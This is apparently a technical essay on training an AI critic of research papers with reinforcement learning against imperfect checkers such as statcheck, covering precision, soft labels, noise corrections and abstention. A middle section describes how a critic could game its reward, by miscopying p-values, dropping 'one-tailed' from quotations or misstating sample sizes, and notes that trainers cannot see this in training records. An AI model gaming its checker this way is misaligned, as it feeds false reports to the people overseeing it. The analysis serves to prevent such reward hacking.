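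Statcheck's own figures suggest that the word "Bonferroni" would be a poor trigger by itself. Even in papers that used a correction, the program flagged only about 14% of the results it read, not far above the 9.7% in the whole collection. A critic that reported any result from such a paper would rarely be rewarded. To be rewarded nearly every time, it would also have to notice that the printed p-value doesn't fit the test statistic, and a critic with that skill can find real errors too. Training on fixed papers would therefore probably produce a critic that reports both real errors and benign flags, and is about as precise as statcheck. It would be less precise if it learned a shortcut that favours benign flags, such as reporting only p-values that look too high.

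That forecast is an inference. Researchers have found that scattered, persistent errors did little damage to small coding models, and that an easy wrong response prevailed over a correct one in a toy task that rewarded both equally. Nobody has measured how often a critic's early reports point to benign flags, or whether the critic recognises those sooner than real errors.

### A critic that sends its own claims to the checker

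The trainer could instead let the critic quote a result and run the checker on the quotation. This could help with tables, most of which statcheck skips, because the critic could copy a row into the format that statcheck reads. But it would also let the critic influence the checker's input.

The crudest way to exploit this is to miscopy a digit. If a paper correctly reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .036" and the critic writes "p = .36", statcheck will flag the quotation every time. Language models make such mistakes by accident, and training would make them more frequent because each one would earn a reward.

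A critic can also trigger a false error report by leaving words out of a quotation, because statcheck's optional allowance for one-tailed tests depends on keywords in the text. Suppose a paper prints "t(28) = 1.80, p = .041, one-tailed". With the allowance turned on, statcheck accepts the full quotation. If the critic omits "one-tailed", the program calculates a two-tailed p-value of .083 and reports a gross inconsistency.

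A trainer can block both tricks by requiring every quotation to appear word for word in the paper and by searching the whole paper for the keywords. The quotation rule fails for tables, because a row rewritten as a sentence appears nowhere in the text. It also fails for GRIM, where the critic has to say how many answers a mean is based on. In the earlier example, the mean of 3.45 came from 20 answers, but a critic that enters all 25 participants gets a flag. With 25 answers, only one in four two-decimal means is possible, so entering the wrong number would be rewarded about three times in four.

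A critic can use exploits of this kind on almost any paper, and some of them work every time. In the arithmetic experiments, a common trigger that occurred with wrong answers led to collapse. It is again an inference that a critic would collapse too, but a safer one than the forecast for fixed papers, because the critic writes the trigger itself, as the arithmetic models did.

The trainer would not see the problem in the training records under either arrangement. Moya and colleagues prove this for a checker that accepts every correct response. The complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, as long as the record contains no other information about correctness. This is because the truth of a response never enters the calculation. A trainer would see the same rising reward whether the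 critic was learning to find real errors or to flag corrected p-values.

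## What precision makes raw flags usable

The trainer has to judge the flags before training begins, because a rising reward doesn't show whether the critic is finding real errors. Precision is the natural measure, since people can estimate it by reading the flags alone. How high it has to be depends on how common errors are and how much harm a false flag does. Average precision across all flags can also hide a class of results that the critic always gets wrong.

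### Precision above the base rate

The least a trainer can demand is a positive J, since training on a checker with a negative J makes the critic worse. Comparing precision with the base rate shows whether J is positive. Let b be the base rate and f the share of all results that the checker flags. Then

f = b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR

precision = b · TPR / f

Subtracting b from the precision and collecting terms gives

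precision − b = b(1 − b) · J / f

Since b, 1 − b and f are all positive, the left side has the same sign as J. J is therefore positive exactly when a flagged result is more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen one. In the invented example, the right side is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.779 / 0.06, or 0.617, which matches the difference between the precision of 67% and the base rate of 5%.

This bar is very low and rules out little besides checkers that flag correct results at a higher rate than errors. A checker that flagged 600 of the 10,000 results with a precision of 6% would clear it with a J of 0.013. Statcheck's flags on Schmidt's two papers probably clear it too, though only 14% of them were right. If statcheck missed no errors among the 137 results it checked in those papers, the base rate was 3.6% and J was 0.77.

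Precision alone also doesn't show which of two checkers would train a critic better. Suppose a stricter program flags only 100 of the 500 wrong results and none of the sound ones. Its precision is 100%, but its J is 0.20. If the errors are random and an untrained critic picks results at random, the gap in average advantage between good and bad reports is 2.01 with this program and 3.28 with the original checker. The original would therefore train the critic faster, despite its lower precision. If the critic can learn the checker's mistakes, the strict program is safer because it has no benign flags to exploit. Gupta and Joshi list whether to maximise precision or J as an open disagreement, and the answer may depend partly on whether the errors are random or learnable.

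Flags that are precise enough to use at the start of training may not be later, because their precision must exceed the base rate of real errors among the results that the critic reports. Once all of a critic's mistaken reports concern corrected p-values, J is negative, so precision is below the base rate. If half of its reports concern real errors, the base rate is 50% and precision is 44%.

### A penalty for mistaken reports

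So far a report has earned 1 or 0, so a critic lost nothing by making a doubtful one. Now suppose that a confirmed report earns 1, an unconfirmed report costs λ, and saying nothing earns 0. If a report has a chance q of being confirmed, it earns q − (1 − q)λ on average. Reporting pays when this is positive, which means when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the chance has to exceed 50%, and with λ = 9 it has to exceed 90%. In a large group, GRPO's scaling doesn't change which option earns more, so these thresholds stay the same.

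A critic can learn the chance for a class of results that it recognises, though not for each result. Let q be the share of a class that the checker flags and e the share that is wrong. The critic should report the class when e is above the bar, but if the trainer rewards raw flags, it learns to report the class when q is above the bar. Rewarding raw flags therefore trains the critic to make false reports when q is above the bar and e is below it, and not to report real errors when e is above the bar and q is below it. The second problem would occur with errors in tables that statcheck doesn't read, if the trainer penalised every report without a flag.

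Suppose the critic has learned to detect when a p-value doesn't fit its test statistic. Among the 10,000 results, it detects all 500 wrong ones, the 150 corrected p-values and the 50 other sound results that the checker flags.

| Class | Results | Flag rate q | True error rate e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected p-values | 150 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Other mismatches | 550 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Both classes together | 700 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
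| All remaining results | 9,300 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A critic that can't tell the first two classes apart sees only the combined row. With λ = 1, both rates are above the bar of 0.50, so rewarding raw flags trains the same behaviour as rewarding true errors would. With λ = 3, the bar is 0.75, and rewarding raw flags encourages the critic to report all 700 mismatches, even though too few of them are errors to justify reporting them all.

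Once the critic can recognise corrected p-values, no penalty will stop it from reporting them, because their flag rate is 1 and the bar is always below 1. A heavier penalty can make things worse. With λ = 5, for example, the bar is 0.83, just above the flag rate of the other mismatches, so a fully trained critic would report all 150 corrected p-values and none of the 500 real errors.

### Precision class by class

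The trainer can't predict that outcome from the overall precision of 67%, and needs the precision of each class that a critic might learn to recognise. In the example, leaving out the corrected p-values raises precision from 67% to 89% but raises J only from 0.78 to 0.79. The critic would then lose λ for every corrected p-value it reported.

A program can do this by applying a rule, so nobody has to review the flags one by one. Whoever writes the rule has to know that corrections cause benign flags, which statcheck's developers have already documented. For Bonferroni corrections, the rule could drop a flag if the paper names the correction and the printed p-value is a whole multiple of the recalculated one, allowing for rounding. It would drop the flag on the author who multiplied .0362 by three but keep the flag on the author who copied .11 from the wrong line, because her paper mentions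 no correction.

A rule can allow for the Huynh-Feldt and Greenhouse-Geisser corrections even when ε is unknown, because ε has a lower limit. In a simple repeated-measures design, that limit is 1 divided by the numerator degrees of freedom. For Schmidt's F(3, 21) = 3.37, ε must lie between one third and 1, so the corrected p-value must lie between .038 and .109. The printed .053 is in that range. If the paper had printed .53 by mistake, neither correction could explain it, and the flag would stay.

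Statcheck's results on the 48 hand-checked papers suggest how much such rules could achieve. With the one-tailed search on, removing the eleven flags caused by Huynh-Feldt corrections raises precision from 60% to 78%. Also removing the seven for "p = .000", which a program can recognise from the string alone, raises it to 97%. These figures are optimistic because both kinds of benign flag were found in these same papers. New papers will contain other kinds, including corrections that push a p-value above .05, which the hand-coded set left out.

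A crude rule can discard too many flags. For example, a trainer might discard all flags from papers that mention a correction. In the papers where Nuijten and colleagues looked for corrections, this would have discarded 798 flags to remove the 97 they linked to a correction. Many of the other 701 were probably real errors, and a critic trained without them might learn not to flag any paper that mentions a correction.

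### Judges of known accuracy

If the argument so far is right, class-by-class precision should matter more than an overall score. Experiments that train models with checkers of different quality offer a partial test. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions with reference answers and model responses, half of them correct, to measure how well a judge recognises correct responses. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, using each of five judges as the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with accuracy at or below 81% left the model worse than before training, and those at or above 92% improved it.

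Half of the test set is correct and half is incorrect, so a judge's accuracy is the average of its true positive and true negative rates. J is therefore twice the accuracy minus one.

| Judge | Accuracy | J | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 0.22 | Worse |
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 66.95% | 0.34 | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 | Better |
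| gpt-oss-20b | 94.80% | 0.90 | Better |

All five judges have a positive J, so if their errors were random, all five should have improved the model. Rad and colleagues saw improvement in code training at a J of 0.3. Yet a judge with a J of 0.62 damaged the model, which suggests that its errors followed patterns the model could learn, or that it judged the model's own responses less well than those in the test set. Either way, precision above the base rate is not enough to make a reward safe. The experiment doesn't locate a threshold, because no judge fell between 81% and 92% and the five differ in more than accuracy.

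In other results, a judge's accuracy was only loosely tied to the gains from using it. Gupta and Joshi describe a trained judge, xVerify, that classified answers far better than math-verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more than math-verify did. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a benchmark than specialised reward models but still trained better models. In one system, a checker with a precision of only 25 to 39% helped when its verdicts were used just to weight votes.

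The most favourable evidence for a precise but incomplete checker comes from *JURY-RL* (2026), which trains models on mathematics without answer keys. The model answers each problem several times, and a program tries to prove the most common answer in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean can't certify that the formal statement matches the original problem, so a wrong answer can still pass. Gupta and Joshi report that the method's precision is 84.5% and that, in one comparison, a model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, against 35.56 for a model trained with the correct answers.

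In another experiment, *JURY-RL* varied the number of attempts the program had to prove an answer. This substantially changed the share of correct answers it accepted, but the trained models ended at similar accuracy. Missing some correct answers did little harm in that setting, but rejections are not always so harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based programs, which rarely accept a wrong mathematics answer, accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. In Yan and colleagues' test, math-verify had an accuracy of 67%. If it made almost no false acceptances, it accepted only about a third of the correct responses. Its precision would then have been close to 100%, and the model still got worse.

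### Why a 92% judge of mathematics answers is no guide for papers

The 92% from Yan and colleagues can't serve directly as the standard for a checker of papers, because their test set has a larger share of wrong answers than a research literature is likely to have. A judge that is right about 92% of correct and 92% of incorrect responses has a precision of 92% on their test set, but only 38% in a literature where 5% of results are wrong. The harmful judge at 81%, again assuming equal error rates, would have a precision of 18% in that literature. The invented checker's precision of 67% therefore compares well with that of judges that helped, and its overall accuracy of 97% looks even better.

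On a balanced set, however, the invented checker would score only 89%, between the judges that harmed and those that helped. With its one-tailed search on, Statcheck would score 91% on the results it can read, but 75% if we also count Schmidt's estimate of the errors it never reads. Its score can therefore fall inside the gap between 81% and 92% or below it, depending on which results we include.

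The tasks also differ in how easily a wrong response can earn a reward. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem earns one only if it happens to match the answer key or the comparison wrongly accepts it. In one system that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model's own majority answer served as the key. Only 37% of those keys were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong key either. A research critic lacks this protection because it looks for p-values that don't fit their test statistics, which is exactly what a benign flag marks. Its responses will therefore match the checker's wrong labels far more often than chance would predict.

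The measured error rates also may not last. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models writing the answers became stronger, though that measurement came from outside reinforcement learning. Statcheck's verdict on a fixed paper can't change, but the mix of results that a critic sends to the lookup can. Plesner and colleagues also caution that aggregate error rates don't fully describe what a model learns from.

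### What programmers tolerate

We still need a value for λ to set the bar λ / (1 + λ), and it depends on who will read the critic's reports. Software engineers have long used a similar product, the static-analysis tool, which examines source code without running it and lists likely bugs. Many of these turn out to be harmless.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed account of Google's experience. Google allows no false positives in checks that stop a program from compiling, and up to 10% in warnings that appear during code review. Tricorder, the platform that shows these warnings, has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons. If an analyser's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10%, the Tricorder team switches the analyser off until its developers improve it. Sadowski and colleagues first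 chose the 10% somewhat arbitrarily, but say that it seems to satisfy developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

Requiring at least 90% useful warnings corresponds to λ = 9. Google also applies this minimum to each analyser separately, so a good analyser can't make up for a bad one. In the invented example, this rule would switch off the flags on corrected p-values at once, and the remaining flags, at 89% useful, would just miss the minimum.

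Other companies' figures are similar or somewhat more lenient. Coverity, which sells a static-analysis tool, reports that false positives averaged below 14% in its scans of open-source software, counting only those that somebody identified. According to TechBeacon, Facebook aims for developers to fix 70 to 80% of the bugs its tools report, which would correspond to a λ between about 2.3 and 4.

These rates measure what people do with a warning, which isn't quite the same as precision. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action, even if the warning is correct. A mistaken warning that leads someone to make the code clearer doesn't count as one. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, explains that companies judge rules by how often developers act on them because nobody knows the true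 number of bugs in industrial code. Developers at Google complained roughly once a week that a check was wrong, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team responsible for the check reworded its message.

Unimportant warnings also count against a tool, according to Abseil, a Google website for programmers. In one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, an earlier tool for Java. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%, because many of the warnings described real bugs that weren't worth fixing. By that standard, Bianchi and colleagues' checker of AI papers looks much worse than its 83% precision suggests, because only about 27% of its flags were both correct and potentially important.

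A critic of papers may need to be even more precise. A programmer can dismiss a warning with a click, but judging a flag on a paper takes several minutes, and the PubPeer reports showed how authors react to mistaken flags made public. But the tolerance figures apply to the final reports that people read. Training may succeed with less precise flags if their errors are random, and a trainer can filter the critic's output afterwards.

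Precision also depends on when a check runs. Google's developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already in use. Sadowski and colleagues explain that testing and other methods have usually caught the serious bugs by then. Similarly, reviewers have already read published papers, so a check may be more precise on manuscripts than on the published papers a trainer would collect.

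Regular use of a checker can also lower its precision. Chou (2005) observed in *False positives over time* that developers fix the real defects in source code and leave the false positives in place. If authors ran the hypothetical checker before publication and corrected half of the 400 real errors it flags, the 200 benign flags would remain, and precision would fall from 67% to 50%.

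## Judging a sample to set soft labels and correct the reward

A trainer can estimate the precision of each class of flags without having people check every flag. Suppose people judge 60 of the 600 flags in the invented example, picked at random. On average, 15 will be corrected p-values, all of them benign, and 45 will be ordinary mismatches, 40 of them real errors. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real errors is 0 to 20% for corrected p-values and 77 to 95% for ordinary mismatches. The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so even this small sample shows which class should get the higher reward.

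Judging 60 flags at five minutes each takes five hours. The same 60 judgements would give almost the same ranges for a collection of 100,000 flags, which would take 8,300 hours to judge in full. This is the main argument for judging a sample. A few causes produce most benign flags, and a person who has looked at fifteen corrected p-values learns little from looking at a thousand more.

### Soft labels

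To apply the sample to the other flags, the trainer sorts all 600 into classes with a rule that a program can follow, such as the earlier rule for Bonferroni corrections. The reward for reporting a flag of class c is then a soft label:

s_c = real errors among the judged flags of class c / judged flags of class c

In the example, corrected p-values have a label of 0 and the 450 ordinary mismatches have a label of 0.89, so the total reward for reporting each flag once is 450 × 0.89, or about 400. The total is about the same under full adjudication, where the reward is 1 for each of the 400 real errors.

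If the estimates are accurate, the expected reward is also correct. When a critic reports a random flag from class c, the flag is a real error with probability s_c, so rewards based on full adjudication would average s_c, the same as the soft label. If the critic picks class c with probability w_c, both kinds of reward average Σ w_c · s_c, whatever the mix of classes.

In the earlier example, two of eight responses to a paper report a real error and two report a corrected p-value. Soft labels reward only the first two, which receive an advantage of +1.73, while the other six receive −0.58. The advantages would be the same if a person had judged both flags.

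The argument assumes that the critic's choice of flags within a class doesn't depend on which ones are real. A critic that could recognise the 50 benign flags among the ordinary mismatches would still earn 0.89 for raising each one, the same as for a real error. Soft labels give it no incentive to leave them out, whereas full adjudication does.

### Classes that are too coarse or too fine

If the trainer puts all flags in one class, every flag earns 0.67. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the critic learns what it would learn from raw flags, and the five hours of judging are wasted.

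A class can also be too coarse in a less obvious way. Suppose 30 of the 50 benign flags among the ordinary mismatches are for results printed as "p = .000". The critic earns 0.89 each time it reports one of these, but an average of only 0.71 for reporting a real error, because the checker flags only 80% of real errors. Reporting "p = .000" then earns the most reward, as reporting corrected p-values did before.

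How flags are divided into classes matters for real checkers too. On the 48 hand-checked papers, giving Huynh-Feldt corrections and "p = .000" their own classes would raise the soft label of statcheck's other flags from 0.60 to 0.97. Whether a flag on "p = .000" should earn 0 or 1 depends on what the trainer wants the critic to report, so no sample can settle it.

If the classes are too fine, each has too few judgements to estimate its share of real errors. If 60 judged flags are spread evenly over 20 classes, each class has three. Even if all three are real errors, the true share in that class could be anywhere between 44 and 100%. The trainer can reasonably start with one class for each known cause of benign flags, then split a class when the benign flags people find in it share a visible feature.

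### Soft labels under GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a soft label. Suppose only one in five flags of some class is a real error, so the soft label for that class is 0.2. In a paper with one such flag, two of eight responses report it and the other six earn nothing. The mean reward is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.087, and the two responses each get an advantage of +1.73. They would get the same advantage if the soft label were 1. The size of a soft label therefore has no effect unless the responses to one paper earn at least two different rewards above zero.

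A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The response with a label of 0.2 then receives +0.15 and the one with a label of 0.89 receives +0.67, so doubtful flags have less influence on training. This makes Dr. GRPO the better choice for soft labels, though a label of exactly 0 works under both methods.

### Backward correction

Soft labels leave the reward for unflagged results at zero, although 100 of the 9,400 unflagged results in the example are wrong. Backward correction changes the rewards for flagged and unflagged results, using the checker's two error rates:

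corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

The observed reward is 1 for a flagged result and 0 for any other. Cai and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove that the corrected reward is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true reward on average. The proof takes one line for each kind of report. The observed reward averages TPR for real errors and FPR for sound results, so the corrected reward averages

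- for a real error: (TPR − FPR) / J = J / J = 1
- for a sound result: (FPR − FPR) / J = 0

In the invented example, the false positive rate is 0.021 and J is 0.779. A report of a flagged result earns (1 − 0.021) / 0.779, or about 1.257, and a report of an unflagged one earns −0.021 / 0.779, or about −0.027. The checker flags 80% of real errors, so reports of real errors earn an average of 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.027, or about 1.00. The extra 0.257 for each flagged error offsets the low reward for reporting errors the checker misses.

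Unlike a soft label, this correction doesn't depend on the base rate. If the checker's errors are random, the correction remains right when the critic starts to report more real errors. But it increases the variance of the reward, which becomes FPR · (1 − FPR) / J² for a sound result and TPR · (1 − TPR) / J² for a real error. The table shows how both rewards spread out as J shrinks, for checkers with equal false positive and false negative rates.

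| Error rate in each direction | J | Reward if flagged | Reward if not flagged | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.45 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 |

To estimate an average reward with a standard error of 0.1, a trainer would need about 14 reports if the error rate is 10% and about 600 if it is 40%.

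### Why the correction only rescales the update

Backward correction has no effect in standard GRPO. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO cancels both when it normalises rewards by the group mean and standard deviation. If two of eight responses earn 1.26 and six earn −0.03 after correction, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without it. Both research groups that tested the correction noticed this and changed the normalisation.

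Cai and colleagues compare each corrected reward with the average of the other responses in the group and divide by a scale that does not depend on the current group. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use Dr. GRPO in most experiments. For standard GRPO, they estimate the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had:

σ² ≈ Var(corrected rewards) − [m · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m) · FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

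Here m is the mean corrected reward in the group and FNR is the false negative rate. The part after the minus sign is the variance that the checker's errors add. In the group of eight, this estimate gives advantages of +1.92 and −0.64.

With either method, all flagged reports in a group still receive the same advantage. Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean cancels the false positive rate, and the correction multiplies all advantages by 1/J. This is much like weakening the KL penalty. It can make up for the slower learning that random errors cause, but a critic can't learn to prefer real errors to corrected p-values from a single pair of error rates.

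### Forward correction

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which avoids dividing by J. It changes each response's weight in the update. A rewarded response gets a weight equal to the false negative rate, and an unrewarded response gets that rate minus one. The invented checker misses 20% of real errors, so the weights are +0.2 for a report of a flagged result and −0.8 for any other report.

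Reports of real errors then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero. Reports of sound results average 0.021 × 0.2 − 0.979 × 0.8, or −0.78, which is −J. Training therefore makes reports of sound results less likely. It has no direct effect on reports of real errors, but they become more likely because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. On average, the update points in the same direction as one from a perfect checker and is J times as large. The two weights always differ by 1, so the variance stays bounded when J is small.

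The formula needs only one error rate, which helps in mathematics, where rule-based checkers mainly reject correct answers and a second checker can review the rejections. For a research critic, the formula needs the rate at which the checker misses errors. People who judge flags can't measure this, because they learn how many flags are benign but never see the missed errors. In the example, only about one unflagged result in 94 is wrong, so finding 20 missed errors would take almost 1,900 judgements. Planting errors in sound papers, as Bianchi and colleagues did, takes fewer judgements, but planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

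Forward correction can also teach a critic to avoid sound criticisms, such as pointing out a missing control group. When all eight responses to a paper report unflagged results, GRPO makes no change, but forward correction gives each response −0.8, so the critic would learn to avoid whatever it had reported.

The false negative rate may also matter less than the derivation implies. The two weights are the raw reward minus 0.8, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the estimate to make a difference in practice, because batches are finite and the training software clips large updates.

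### Results with estimated error rates

In their tests with real checkers, Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics with a rule-based checker. They sent a random 10% of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model that checks answers, and used its verdicts to estimate the false negative rate. If the rules accept 40 of 100 answers and TinyV overturns two of six sampled rejections, then an estimated 20 of the 60 rejections are wrong. Adding the 40 accepted answers gives 60 correct answers, of which the checker missed 20, a false negative rate of 33%. This method treats every accepted answer as correct, which would be a poor assumption for statcheck's flags.

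The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that answers rescued by TinyV also earned the reward.

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
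| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Appeals without forward correction lowered accuracy in three of the four models. On the first model, the method needed only 8,255 calls to TinyV and no human judgements. With eight attempts per problem, however, forward correction beat the rules for only two of the four models.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates before training. They set aside 20% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. They counted how often each reward model accepted the wrong answers and rejected the right ones. For code, they did the same with bugs added to correct programs. The results below are for Dr. GRPO with backward correction.

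| Task and reward model | FPR | FNR | J | Trained model | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| | | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| | | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code, RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
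| | | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

All six scores rose, but another comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues suggests that chance can produce differences of this size. They also trained Qwen3-0.6B using standard GRPO with the corrected rewards, without adjusting the standard deviation. Their argument implies that this should be equivalent to uncorrected training, yet with one reward model it scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for uncorrected training. This 3.7-point gap is larger than four of the six gains in the table.

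In their experiments with random errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% after correction with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, compared with 65.7% when it trained on perfect rewards. This is odd because a correction can't supply more information than a perfect checker. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as a regulariser, a technique that helps a model generalise. Another possibility is that the KL penalty held the model back and the larger advantages partly overcame it. In that case, the same rescaling might also have improved the run with perfect rewards.

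### How many judgements the error rates need

El Mansouri and colleagues derive how many judged cases are enough to estimate J. To come within a fraction δ of the true value, except with probability η, a trainer needs at least

m = 2 · ln(4/η) / (δ² · J²)

cases of each kind, right and wrong. For the invented checker, coming within 20% with 95% confidence takes 361 wrong results and 361 sound ones. For a checker with a J of 0.4, it takes about 1,370 of each. The formula is a cautious bound, so fewer will often do. But if only 5% of results are wrong, people would have to check more than 7,000 random results to find 361 errors.

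That would be a poor use of the judges' time, since a mistaken estimate of J mostly changes the size of the update. Cai and colleagues deliberately gave their corrections the wrong error rates. Forward correction was barely affected. Backward correction tolerated underestimates but did worse with overestimates, which make the divisor too small and inflate the rewards. A trainer with a few hundred judgements available would usually gain more from finding out which classes of flags are benign.

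### Errors that depend on the question

Both corrections assume that all sound results are equally likely to be flagged by mistake and that all real errors are equally likely to be missed. The corrected p-values violate the first assumption because they are flagged more often than other sound results. In the example, backward correction gives the 9,500 sound results an average reward of zero, as proved. But each of the 150 corrected p-values gets a reward of 1.26, while the other 9,350 sound results average −0.02. Reports of real errors average 1.00, so reporting corrected p-values still brings the highest reward.

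Cai and colleagues describe this remaining bias as a covariance between the checker's mistakes and the features of a response that training can make more or less likely. The covariance is zero when the mistakes are random. They recommend improving the checker, or modelling its reliability case by case, when superficial features predict its verdicts. Soft labels by class are a simple form of case-by-case modelling. Corrected p-values, treated as a separate class, can easily be given a soft label of 0, but backward correction can't be applied to them because a class without real errors has no true positive rate and therefore no J.

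The corrections can still work when the checker's error rates depend somewhat on the response. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues made the checker reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers in every format. Training without correction gave an average accuracy of 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%. Backward correction raised it to 31.2% and forward correction to 31.9%. But only the false negatives depended on the format, so the model had no phrase or pattern that would reliably earn an undeserved reward.

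Forward correction failed when the errors depended on the question. Gupta and Joshi identify it as the correction that didn't help with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys. They add that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

### A weak verifier as a vote weight

Work in mathematics also provides some evidence on whether to give doubtful verdicts less weight or discard everything that fails the check. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems without answer keys. A model answers each problem 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the key. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If the most common answer is wrong, this rewards the mistake and makes it more common.

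To prevent this, a second small model reads each response and writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's output matches the response, the response counts as verified and gets several votes, for example five, while all others get one. The verifier was poor, and only 25 to 39% of the responses it approved were correct. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly 13 to 20% of all responses were correct, so its approval at least roughly doubled the odds that a response was correct.

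The extra votes improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The gains averaged 1.5 to 2.9 points across the benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. When Liao and colleagues counted only verified responses, training became less reliable and accuracy fell.

For example, suppose seven responses give the right answer but none passes verification, while one response with a wrong answer passes. If a verified response counts as five votes and an unverified one as one, the right answer wins seven to five. A hard filter would count only the verified response, so the wrong answer would win. The verifier missed about half of the correct responses, so a hard filter would often discard correct responses.

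The vote weight differs somewhat from a soft label because Liao and colleagues tuned it instead of estimating it from judged cases, and the final reward was still 0 or 1. They also relied on many answers to the same question, which looking up one flagged p-value doesn't provide. Still, the result suggests that a trainer shouldn't discard a class of flags just because its precision is low, as long as the reward reflects that precision.

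A verifier can be too weak to help. With a verifier of half a billion parameters, the average score of a model of the same size fell from 15.7% to 14.3%. The verifier often copied the response's answer into its program and printed it, so wrong answers passed as easily as right ones.

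## Rewards that let the critic abstain

Soft labels still give every report a score, even when the flag behind it is doubtful. A trainer can instead let the critic answer "cannot tell" for a reward of zero, so it doesn't have to guess. Another option is masking, which means giving no training signal for flags of doubtful kinds. A critic that can abstain still learns from the hard cases, whereas masking removes them from its training.

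### Chow's rule

A critic that may abstain needs a reward of +1 for a right verdict, 0 for "cannot tell" and −λ for a wrong verdict. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to classify an item. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong classification, 0 for a right one and c for declining. If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so declining is better when p is below 1 − c.

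The three-valued reward is the same rule on another scale. Its best and worst rewards differ by 1 + λ, and abstaining earns 1 less than the best, so rescaling that range to 1 gives c = 1/(1 + λ). The threshold 1 − c is then λ/(1 + λ), the same as the one derived earlier for reports.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the two-class case. Suppose the trainer shows the critic each of the 600 flags in the invented example and asks whether it is a real error or a benign discrepancy. With λ = 3, c is 0.25. The critic should answer "real error" when the chance of one is above 75%, "benign" when it is below 25%, and "cannot tell" in between. A critic that can't recognise corrected p-values can only tell that 67% of flags are real, so it should abstain on all 600. Once it can recognise them, it should call the 150 flags on corrected p-values benign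 and the other 450 real errors. Of those 450, 89% are real, but the critic only needs to know that the share is above 75%. With λ = 1, there is no range in which it should abstain, because one of the two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

The penalty for abstaining can also vary from item to item, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A trainer could penalize "cannot tell" more heavily for a result that a paper's main claim depends on.

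### Why models guess

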